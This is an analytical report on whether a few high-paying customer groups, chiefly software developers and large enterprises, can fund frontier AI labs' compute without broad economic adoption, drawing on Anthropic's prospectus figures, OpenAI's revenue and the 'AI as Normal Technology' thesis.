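# Can a Few High-Paying Customer Groups Fund Frontier AI Development?

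## The claim that AI progress must wait for broad adoption

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They keep buying more compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run these models. One argument for expecting slow AI progress is that customers must eventually pay for this compute, but most of the economy takes decades to adopt a new technology, so progress inside the labs must wait for broad adoption to fund it. This report calls this the dependence claim.

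The narrow-revenue argument is a reply to the claim that AI progress must wait for broad adoption. Software developers, large enterprises and a small share of heavy users already pay a great deal for AI, and their spending may be enough to fund the next models, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

### How a lab turns money into better models

A lab rents or reserves compute in data centres full of specialised chips. The industry often measures this compute in gigawatts, the electric power that the machines draw. Some of it goes to training a model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, first on an enormous body of text and then on tasks whose results a person or a program can score. With more compute, a lab can train a larger model, train it for longer, and test more ideas before committing to one. Much of the remaining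 compute goes to inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests.

Customers pay for inference, which labs measure in tokens, small units of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A subscriber usually pays a flat monthly fee for a chatbot or a coding tool. A business that builds a model into its own software usually pays by the token through an API, the interface through which one program calls another. Customers are less likely to drop subscriptions than API spending, which a big client can cut off easily, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) points out.

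Losing a large customer lowers a lab's run-rate revenue, the figure that labs most like to publish. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a year. If a lab takes in $1 billion in March, its run rate is $12 billion, even though it hasn't earned that much. If a client worth $100 million a month leaves in April, the run rate drops by $1.2 billion.

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models lead to better products and wider adoption, adoption brings in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Friar reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. That is roughly $10 billion of annualised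 revenue per gigawatt in each of the three years.

The close match between compute and revenue doesn't show which drives the other. Friar herself partly credits compute with driving revenue, writing that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Compute may have increased revenue at least as much as revenue paid for compute.

Labs also have to order compute long before they know what they will earn, so they buy based on a forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the danger in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. If that growth continued, revenue could pass $1 trillion by the time the capacity was ready. But if Anthropic ordered compute on that scale and revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said,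 nothing could keep the company from going bankrupt. He therefore buys less compute than the trend would justify.

In the short run, how much a lab can spend depends on how much adoption it and its financiers expect. Progress can outpace actual adoption for a while on borrowed or invested money, but a wrong forecast can ruin the company.

### The normal-technology thesis

The best-known case for expecting adoption to take decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but slowly.

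Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require new kinds of organisation, new norms and new laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the stages with an example in which a language model is followed by an AI code editor built on it, then by individuals making simple apps, and at some later point by software tailored to each user.

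Each stage has its own constraints, and one is safety. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which reveals the diagnosis in old records but doesn't help predict sepsis in a new patient. Organisations are also slow to adapt. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole plants around the production line before they gained much.

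Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI is following this pattern, and that the usual statistics obscure it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In a September 2025 companion guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that deployment is not diffusion. OpenAI can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people at once, but almost a year after it gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Both figures are old by the standards of this field, but they still show that use can lag far behind access.

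The stages also feed back into one another. Self-driving cars are the main example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which engineers used to improve the technology further. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, repeated a similar cycle in a few hours. The cars needed more than two decades because, for safety, each round of driving could be only somewhat larger than the last. Even where no lives are at stake, an organisation's staff have never written down much of what they know, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI developers will have to learn sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm, among customers who may not want to share their data.

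### Money and experience

Slow adoption could therefore hold the labs back in two ways. It could leave them short of money, as in Friar's loop, or short of experience with the failures and corrections that a system meets only in real use and needs in order to improve. People tend to use the word "diffusion" for both problems, but they call for different answers. A lab with one very rich customer would have enough money but would learn almost nothing about how its systems perform in hospitals, for example.

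Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI now needs experience from real use to progress. Narayanan put it most briefly on a slide headed "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", where he wrote that AI has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, restated the idea to him in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* They describe two delays. Developers must wait for a system to fail in real conditions and yield data, and people may not want to be the guinea pigs in the meantime.

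Neither the essay nor the guide argues that too few paying customers will leave the labs short of compute, though two passages come close. The essay lists computational and cost limits among the things that might slow new methods, but doesn't connect those costs to adoption. The AI as Normal Technology guide suggests that AI companies are reluctantly accepting that their "path to success" lies in building products and encouraging people to use them, but this is a remark about business strategy, and the guide draws no conclusion from it about who pays for research. A third passage points the other way. In arguing that governments could not stop the spread of powerful AI, it describes even the high cost of training a leading model as insignificant for well-funded organisations and states. Ten months later, Amodei explained how a compute order could bankrupt his company, though he was counting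 all of a lab's compute and the passage covers only training.

Kapoor and Narayanan's normal-technology thesis does not depend on how AI development is funded. It is mainly about how soon AI will change the economy, and they say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit. When they restated the labour-market part of the thesis in May 2026, the obstacles they named between a new capability and its economic effect were building products, changing workflows and getting through regulation. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell goes as far as to argue that buying more Nvidia chips cannot speed up this kind of change. On that reading, proving that the labs can pay their bills would not weaken the thesis.

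Friar and Amodei both assert the money link, Friar as a description of a business that is working well and Amodei as a limit on what he dares to buy. *Prologue*, a newsletter essay on whether AI is a bubble, offers a sceptical version. It argues that customers must find each dollar they spend on AI in extra sales, higher prices, lower costs or payroll. Payroll savings recur every year, but a firm can avoid the same hire only once, and it cannot cut the exposed payroll below zero. If labs, chipmakers and lenders all expect their AI revenue to keep compounding after those savings reach their limit, customers must eventually earn more from the wider market. The essay comes from a minor publication, so the argument has to rest on its logic, which seems sound but limited. It implies a ceiling on the growth that savings alone can finance, but does not show how high that ceiling is or why spending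 should fall once it gets there.

None of the three makes the whole dependence claim, which combines the funding loop described by people like Friar with the decades-long timescale from Narayanan and Kapoor. People do make similar claims. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei complained that "economic diffusion" had become a buzzword, a reason people give for AI making no progress or for its progress not mattering. He did not name these people.

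### The narrow-revenue argument in five premises

In the Patel interview, Amodei says that AI models are improving fast and that their spread through the economy is also fast, though somewhat behind. Adoption is very uneven. Individual developers and young startups take up products like Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, many months before a large enterprise that sells food. There, lawyers have to approve the tool, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and the leadership has to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

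Those sums arrived while, on Narayanan and Kapoor's measures, diffusion had hardly begun. Revenue and diffusion are plainly different quantities, and the first can grow very fast while the second is still small. To get from there to the conclusion that the labs need not wait for the rest of the economy takes five premises:

1. Most of the labs' revenue comes from a small part of the economy.
2. With ordinary financing, this revenue covers the cost of compute. Ordinary financing means shares and loans from people who expect a return out of future revenue, as opposed to a government rescue.
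3. The revenue lasts. Customers are not just running trials that they will drop, and rivals do not compete the price away.
4. The revenue can grow as costs grow.
5. The compute that it buys makes AI more capable even if most of the economy never uses it.

The second, third and fourth premises amount to a budget constraint. A lab can carry on while R + F is at least C, where R is a year's revenue from the narrow groups, F is the new money that investors and lenders put in, and C is the year's costs, including what the lab owes on earlier loans. Investors supply F because they expect R to overtake C later, so a lab can run at a loss for years without refuting the argument. A loss that widens while R levels off would count against it, because investors would then have no reason to keep supplying F.

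The required growth would be hard to sustain. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's revenue and compute both roughly tripled each year. Three more years at that rate would raise revenue from $20 billion to $540 billion. Costs need not rise quite as fast as compute, because computing power gets cheaper, but the market of programmers and heavy users would still have to become enormous. Amodei, whose company had grown faster than OpenAI, told Patel that the growth curve cannot continue forever because GDP is only so large.

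The first four premises, if they hold, address only the money link, by establishing that a lab can buy its compute. The last premise concerns the experience link, which puts in doubt whether that compute yields better models without the lessons of wide use. More revenue cannot settle that question. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise in a subject, but they don't extend it to products. Their example is social media companies, which use increasingly general models to recommend posts but still need something like a million lines of other code around them. Someone could therefore agree with them that AI will be slow to reach hospitals and courts and still expect the models inside the labs to improve quickly on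 purchased compute.

### Sufficient for what?

The claim that a few customer groups are enough to fund the labs can mean three things, and how much each premise matters depends on which meaning is intended.

In the weakest sense, a few customer groups can fund frontier AI if their spending lets the labs survive, meaning that the labs keep serving customers and repay what they owe. The revenue must last and cover costs, but it hardly has to grow, since a lab short of money can train new models less often. Even survival is in some doubt. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) mentions open questions about whether the leading labs will ever be sustainably profitable. Because labs could survive while progress is slow, their survival would do little to weaken the claim that progress depends on broad adoption.

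A stronger meaning is that the labs keep scaling at the recent pace, which for OpenAI meant tripling its compute every year. That depends mostly on the market's growth. A narrow market that stayed large and profitable for decades would still not be enough if it stopped growing while the cost of each new generation kept rising.

The last test is whether the money lasts until AI systems can do AI research themselves, after which, on some views, progress would need much less outside support. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will reach recursive self-improvement by 2028, with each model building a better one. If that happens, the narrow customer groups have to pay for only a few more years of scaling, and it matters much less whether their spending lasts or how large their markets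 could eventually become. If it takes 20 years, they have to pay for scaling throughout that time, and this becomes the hardest of the three tests to pass.

This goal is also contested. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the AI as Normal Technology guide that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

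## How concentrated the labs' revenue is

The narrow-revenue argument starts from the premise that most of the labs' revenue comes from a small part of the economy. "Small" could mean four things. A lab might have few customers. Its customers might belong to a few industries. They might use its models for a few tasks, whatever industry they are in. Or they might spend a small share of their budgets on AI, which would suggest that most of their work is unchanged.

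These don't have to go together. Imagine two labs that can each earn $4 billion a year without broad adoption. The first sells an AI coding tool to a bank, a supermarket chain, a hospital group and a carmaker, each of which pays $1 billion a year. It has very few customers and helps them with one task, but they come from unrelated industries, and the bill is a small part of what each of them spends. The second earns its $4 billion from a million freelance programmers who pay $4,000 each. It has many customers, all in one industry, and they probably notice the cost.

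A lab with few customers can lose a large part of its revenue when one of them leaves, so the number of customers mainly indicates whether the revenue will last. Industries, tasks and budgets are better guides to how far AI has spread through the economy, which is what the dependence claim is about.

### Anthropic's customers

The best evidence on who pays a frontier lab is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, with accounts up to the end of June. A week later it filed an amendment that added the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

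More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 30. According to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, these customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average large customer paid about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro, a $20-a-month personal subscription.

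Revenue is also very uneven among the large customers. Rijo gives two more counts from the filing that let us calculate some minimum figures. The first three rows of this table overlap, since a customer that pays $10 million also counts as one that pays at least $1 million.

| Revenue per customer over twelve months | Customers | Combined revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | about 250 | about $10.8 billion or more | about 30% or more |
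| $1 million or more | over 1,900 | about $16 billion or more | about 45% or more |
| $100,000 or more | over 11,900 | $26.1 billion | 74% |
| Under $100,000 | about 40 million | about $9.2 billion | 26% |

About 10,000 of the large customers paid less than $1 million each, or less than $10 billion together, so the other 1,900 must have paid at least $16 billion of the $26.1 billion. In the top row, the five largest customers paid about $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, and each of the other 245 or so paid at least $10 million. So fewer than 2,000 customers supplied nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, and possibly well over half.

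Those five customers accounted for about 25% of revenue over the nine months (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). The top five's share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies that it was about 29% in the first half of the year. If the top five were the same companies throughout, their spending rose from roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a month, while other customers' spending grew faster.

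Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did in 2025. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue that year, but no customer supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Even so, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it expects a limited number of customers to keep supplying a significant portion of its revenue.

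The number of large customers is growing quickly. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article about the prospectus from the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, puts it at about 20 at the end of 2023, more than 950 in September 2025 and 11,900 a year later. Part of this growth comes from the fixed threshold, because an existing customer that spent $20,000 one year and $150,000 the next starts to count as a large customer.

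Nearly all of the large customers must be organisations. Anthropic's count includes "prosumers", its word for individuals who subscribe to AI tools for knowledge work (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). But its most expensive personal plan costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so nobody could reach $100,000 on a single flat-rate subscription.

A single customer can have many users. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. A company that sells to both large firms and individuals also gets much more revenue from the average firm than from the average individual. The 74% figure is therefore good evidence that Anthropic relies on a small number of buying decisions, but weak evidence that few people use its products.

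### Industries, tasks and budgets

Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. That is about 250 companies, far too many to all be technology firms, so Anthropic's buyers come from many industries.

However, those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in quarterly expenses would have paid Anthropic less than $10 million.

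This also limits how much of Anthropic's revenue the biggest American companies can have supplied. The whole Fortune 500 takes in roughly $20 trillion a year, or $5 trillion a quarter. Even if the half who are large Anthropic customers took in and spent all of that money, 0.1% of their expenses would be $5 billion, while Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion. At least two thirds of that revenue must have come from other customers, such as smaller American companies, foreign ones, individuals, and software firms that build Claude into their own products.

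So the "large enterprises" in the narrow-revenue argument are not mainly well-known American companies, at least as direct buyers. Those companies may pay more indirectly, through software that uses Claude. Anthropic's sales are also concentrated in the United States, which supplied nearly two thirds of its revenue in 2025, according to *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 on the confidential draft of the prospectus.

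None of this shows how revenue is divided among industries. Counting buyers can make revenue look more evenly spread than it is, because a retailer that pays $100,000 and a software company that pays $1 billion each count once.

The evidence on tasks comes from what employers pay for each employee's use. On Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, users who did not use the coding tool Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻, or up to about $1,500 a month.

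That comparison is between an average and a top group, so it exaggerates the gap between ordinary programmers and ordinary office staff. It also can't show what share of revenue comes from coding. But it suggests that a small set of tasks brings in far more money per person than the rest.

This could change. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates office software. The company claims Cowork's adoption has outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage, but Claude Code was new and small then, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much money Cowork brings in now. Rijo lists marketing teams among the non-technical staff adopting such tools.

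Budgets show most clearly how narrow the labs' revenue base is. Besides the 0.1% figure, Fried quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who estimates that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software and concludes that "we are so early." Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, or 2.4% of that spending, and some of the revenue came from individuals.

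Investors read this as room to grow. It also weakens the dependence claim, because one lab's revenue rose more than tenfold in a year while its largest potential customers barely changed their spending. But it suggests that these customers are not strongly committed, since a company that spends a thousandth of its budget on something has probably not reorganised its work around it. Anthropic's contracts also often allow customers to reduce usage or terminate with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

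### What cloud sales and resale hide

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies rent out computing power and run marketplaces where their clients can buy other firms' software, often on an existing account. The share of Anthropic's sales made through such marketplaces rose from about 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, 华尔街见闻 reports.

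McEachran treats Anthropic's reliance on Amazon to sell Claude as part of its reliance on a limited number of customers, but the two are different. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, the bank is the customer and Amazon is the distributor. If the bank stops using Claude, Anthropic loses one customer, but a dispute with Amazon could disrupt sales to thousands of companies at once.

At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it on Anthropic's behalf, according to a Reuters account of the draft prospectus cited in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its compute and compete with it in AI.

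Marketplace sales make the labs' revenues harder to compare. When a customer pays $1 through Amazon or Google, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the platform's cut, about 16 cents in 2025, as a marketing cost. It does so on the grounds that it sets the price and provides the service. OpenAI has told investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙. The dispute affects Anthropic's reported revenue, but not which organisations are buying.

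Resale also hides which industries use a lab's models. A software company can buy tokens from Anthropic, build Claude into a product and sell it to thousands of other firms. Anthropic then has one customer, in the software industry, even if the people using the product work in shops, hospitals and law offices. The best-known cases are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which in 2025 supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, then $4 billion, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*.

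Anthropic's customer list therefore makes its revenue look concentrated in fewer industries than actually use its models. It also doesn't show who ultimately pays. A reseller might pay Anthropic out of what its own customers spend, or partly with investors' money. In the first case, some of Anthropic's revenue already depends on demand elsewhere in the economy, which economists call derived demand.

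Some revenue has little to do with ordinary business use. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer tries to copy a model by querying it an enormous number of times and training another model on the answers.

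### OpenAI's larger audience

OpenAI reaches far more people than Anthropic and has relied more on consumers. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI's annualised revenue that month was just over $40 billion, according to the Financial Times, as cited in programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026).

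OpenAI's revenue comes to about $40 a year for each weekly user, so most of those people cannot be paying much. About 170 million subscribers paying $20 a month, or one weekly user in six, would have accounted for all of it. The number paying that much for a personal subscription must have been smaller, because OpenAI also sells to companies and charges software developers by the token. A larger number could be paying less for Go, a cheaper plan. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in Go and the free version, which would let it earn something from people who pay little or nothing.

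Anthropic's annualised revenue in July was $65 billion, according to Willison, so the lab with the smaller audience was earning more. The accounting dispute does not explain the gap. If 48% of Anthropic's sales still went through clouds that kept 16% of each sale, subtracting their share would lower its annualised revenue by about $5 billion.

By then, Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in number of business customers. It first did so in April, according to data from the corporate card company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp estimates adoption from the bills of about 70,000 companies that use its cards. These companies are not a random sample of businesses, and a count of customers doesn't measure how much each one spends.

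OpenAI's revenue is harder to fit into the first premise because its consumer business draws on households in every line of work, not just a few industries. That business may still depend on a minority of users who pay, and a subscription costs them little compared with rent or food. Advertising would make OpenAI more dependent on a mass audience, but ChatGPT gathered that audience in less than four years, not decades. The consumer business therefore counts against the dependence claim for a different reason, which is that very wide adoption can come quickly when people only have to open an app.

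### How far AI has spread

Wide reach is only one part of diffusion. Google's Gemini app also passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to Sacra, but that figure gives equal weight to someone who asks one question a month and someone who works with the app all day.

Among firms, paid use of any one lab's models looks much less common. Anthropic said in a funding announcement that it had more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Bajarin estimates that there are 300 million businesses outside China, so about one in a thousand was a customer. Anthropic has grown enormously since then, but even if all of its 40 million smaller customers were businesses, they would make up only about 13% of that total, and many of them are individuals. These figures underestimate how many firms use AI, because they leave out firms that use only ChatGPT or Gemini and those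 that use Claude through another company's software.

The survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cited found that people used AI for a few percent of their working hours at most, but it predates coding agents like Claude Code. Employers' spending is more recent, though indirect, evidence. Claude Enterprise costs an average of $75 a month per office worker, or $900 a year, which is 1% of the cost of an employee on whom the company spends $90,000. That average covers only people whose employers have already bought the plan. However, low spending doesn't prove that people use AI for little of the day, because simple questions can be cheap to run.

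The first premise holds best for budgets. Anthropic's $17 billion of quarterly revenue comes from a tiny share of what its largest corporate customers spend. The premise also holds for the number of customers, although the top five matter less than they did, and it probably holds for tasks. It does not hold for industries when judged by who buys, and resale makes it hard to tell where the money ultimately comes from. OpenAI clearly fits the premise only in that it receives a small share of each customer's spending. The labs' revenue comes more from small shares of spending across much of the economy than from one small part of it, and those shares are larger wherever people write software.

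## Software development as the largest paying market

Programmers are the clearest example of a narrow group that pays a lot for AI. Rijo notes that Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. A year later, the company said the product's run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*.

### Why programming paid first

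A computer can check much of a programmer's work. Programmers write tests, which are small programs that run software and compare the result with the right answer. A test for an online shop might apply a 10% discount to a $50 order and check that the total is $45. If an AI agent breaks the discount, the test fails within seconds, and the agent can try again before anyone looks at the code. Labs also use tests in training to score huge numbers of attempts without paying people to grade them.

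Hospitals have no similarly easy way to check AI tools, and internal tests missed the flaws in Epic's sepsis tool. A program can also pass all its tests and still be slow, insecure or not what the customer wanted, but software tests catch many mistakes with little effort.

Programming is also entirely digital. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that most non-physical work had moved onto computers long before ChatGPT, which left it ready for automation. That includes accounting, so it can't explain why programming came first. Code has the further advantage of being text, which language models handle best. Programmers also already keep a history of every change, so they can undo an agent's mistake with one command, while a payment to the wrong supplier is harder to take back.

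A single developer can start using a coding agent without anyone else in the company changing how they work. Colleagues still review proposed code changes as before. Factory owners, by contrast, had to redesign whole plants before they benefited from electric motors. The large food company in Amodei's example needs approvals first, but it doesn't have to reorganise its shops.

Even in programming, labs need some experience of real use. The Information reported in mid-2025 that training a model for complex coding work means spending a lot of time with developers, learning how they work and turning that into training data. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI now has to learn by doing. However, the labs can learn this from a single profession, and they already employ many of its members.

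### What one agent task costs

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files and run commands. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks one to find out why customers keep their loyalty points after a refund. The work might go like this:

1. The model searches the code for "refund" and "points", and the program sends back the matching files.
2. The model finds the function that adds points after a purchase, and sees that nothing subtracts them after a refund.
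3. It edits the function and writes a new test for refunded orders.
4. The program runs all the tests. The new one passes, but two old ones fail because another part of the shop relied on the old behaviour.
5. The model reads the error messages, opens the other file, changes it and runs the tests again, until they all pass.
6. It writes a short summary for the developer, who reviews the change.

Each of these stages can take several calls to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to send the whole history of the task every time. Suppose the first call contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, each call adds 2,000 more, and the task takes 30 calls. The last call then contains 68,000 tokens, and the model reads this many in total:

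30 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 29) = 1,170,000 tokens

A chatbot exchange with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer uses 1,000 tokens, so the agent uses over 1,000 times as many. Longer tasks widen the gap. With 60 calls instead of 30, the model would read 3.5 times as many tokens, or 4.1 million.

The difference in price is smaller. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic listed its Claude Fable 5.1 model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If the model writes 500 tokens in each call, the refund task costs about $12 at full price. But labs charge less for text that a model has recently processed. If repeated text costs a tenth as much, the task costs about $2.50, compared with 3 cents for the chatbot answer.

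Programmers' wages make the agent's bill easy to justify. If a developer costs an employer $100 an hour, the agent's $2.50 bill would pay for only 90 seconds of the developer's work. The agent could fail several times and still be worth using if it sometimes saves the developer half an hour.

Second Thoughts estimates that a software engineer running many agents can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. The comparison is informal but plausible. Someone who asks ten short questions a day uses about 3.7 million tokens a year, and four tasks like the refund one would use more.

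Each task is also getting cheaper. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. After such a cut, the same customers would have to run about two thirds more tasks to keep spending as much. Coding revenue can therefore keep growing only if developers find a lot more work for agents to do.

### From Cursor and Copilot to Claude Code

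In mid-2025, Anthropic earned most of its coding revenue by supplying models for other companies' tools. Cursor and GitHub Copilot paid it $1.2 billion a year, according to unnamed sources cited by VentureBeat. That was about three times Claude Code's revenue, which industry reports put at nearly $400 million.

Anthropic's two big customers, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, both had reasons to leave. Microsoft owned Copilot and had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Cursor was trying to reduce its reliance on Anthropic's models to improve its profit margins, which The Information described as probably poor. If so, investors may have been covering part of what Cursor paid Anthropic. OpenAI had also just released GPT-5, and in early comparisons Claude Opus 4 cost about seven times as much per token for some tasks.

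By then Anthropic was also competing with Cursor by selling Claude Code directly to developers. Claude Code passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, according to *meet the father of claude*, a page by the investor Inter Capital. By February 2026 it was earning more than twice what Cursor and Copilot together had paid Anthropic the previous summer. This growth made Anthropic less dependent on those two customers, but no less dependent on programming.

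Figures for the months after February are less reliable. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue above $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June, but cites no source. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note from June, still gives $2.5 billion.

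PitchBook's figure matches Anthropic's February announcement and is probably out of date. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic's total run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in late May. If Claude Code had stayed at $2.5 billion, its share of revenue would have fallen from 18% to 5% during a boom in coding agents, which seems unlikely.

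| Date | Claude Code run rate | Anthropic run rate | Claude Code's share | Source for Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | nearly $0.4 billion | $4 billion to $5 billion | 8% to 10% | industry reports, via VentureBeat |
| February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% | Anthropic |
| End of April 2026 | over $10 billion | $30 billion to $47 billion | 21% to 33% | 虎嗅网, unsourced |
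| June 2026 | over $14 billion | about $50 billion | about 28% | 虎嗅网, unsourced |

The April range is wide because Anthropic's total was rising so fast that the exact date matters. The total had reached about $81 billion by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If Claude Code still supplied 28% of that, it would be earning about $23 billion a year.

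Claude Code may be earning less, because its growth had slowed by August. 虎嗅网 reports that the data firm TickerTrends put Claude Code's growth at 5.2% over the four weeks to August 10, compared with 20.8% for Codex, OpenAI's rival agent. At 5.2% every four weeks, Claude Code would still nearly double in a year, but it grew far faster in the spring. According to 虎嗅网, growth slowed because Claude Code had already won over most of the developers who were easy to convert.

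Cursor also kept growing. Its maker, Anysphere, announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, and Bloomberg reported $2 billion a few months later. Adding this to Anthropic's revenue would count some money twice, because Cursor pays part of its revenue to the labs whose models it uses.

### OpenAI's Codex

Codex grew from about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 to more than 5 million by June 3, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). In August, the head of Codex put the number at 20 million. That figure may not be comparable, because several of OpenAI's July announcements combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks.

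Codex's revenue is much harder to establish than its audience. 虎嗅网 points out that OpenAI offered free usage to attract people, and that there is no public data on how many of them have become high-paying business customers. However, Friar and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, named Codex, ChatGPT Work and the GPT-5.6 models as causes of the company's faster growth in July, according to a transcript obtained by CNBC and reported in 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*. *Ingresos anualizados de OpenAI superan los US$40.000 millones antes de OPI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by La República, also links OpenAI's rise above $40 billion in annualized revenue to demand for Codex and ChatGPT Work.

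OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's business sales then doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). All of these statements come from executives with shares to sell, and none separates coding from other business use.

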